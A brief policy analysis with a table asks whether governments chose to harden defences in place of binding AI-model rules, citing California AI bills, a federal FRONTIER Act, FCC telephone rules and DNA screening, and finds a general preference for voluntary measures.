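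The record is mixed on whether governments are choosing hardening in place of rules on models. If they were, binding rules for defenders should have advanced while rules for developers stalled.

| Area | Binding measure | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI models, California | SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024; the narrower SB 53 became law in 2025 |
| AI models, federal | FRONTIER Act, on risk management and outside evaluation | Before Congress; six companies signed the voluntary accord |
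| AI auditors, California | Validation process | Became law in October 2026 |
| Telephone networks, federal | FCC cybersecurity rules | Dropped in favour of voluntary commitments |
| Synthetic DNA, federal | Mandatory screening for federally funded buyers | Adopted in November 2026; bills to cover other buyers are pending |

Of the five cases, only DNA screening is a clear advance for hardening, and it began well before the argument over AI rules. Federal officials replaced a binding rule for telephone networks with voluntary promises, and chose such promises over a new law for AI models. They seem to generally prefer voluntary measures, for defenders as well as developers. So few cases can't establish that, but nothing in them suggests that a government that declines to regulate models will put the effort into hardening instead.
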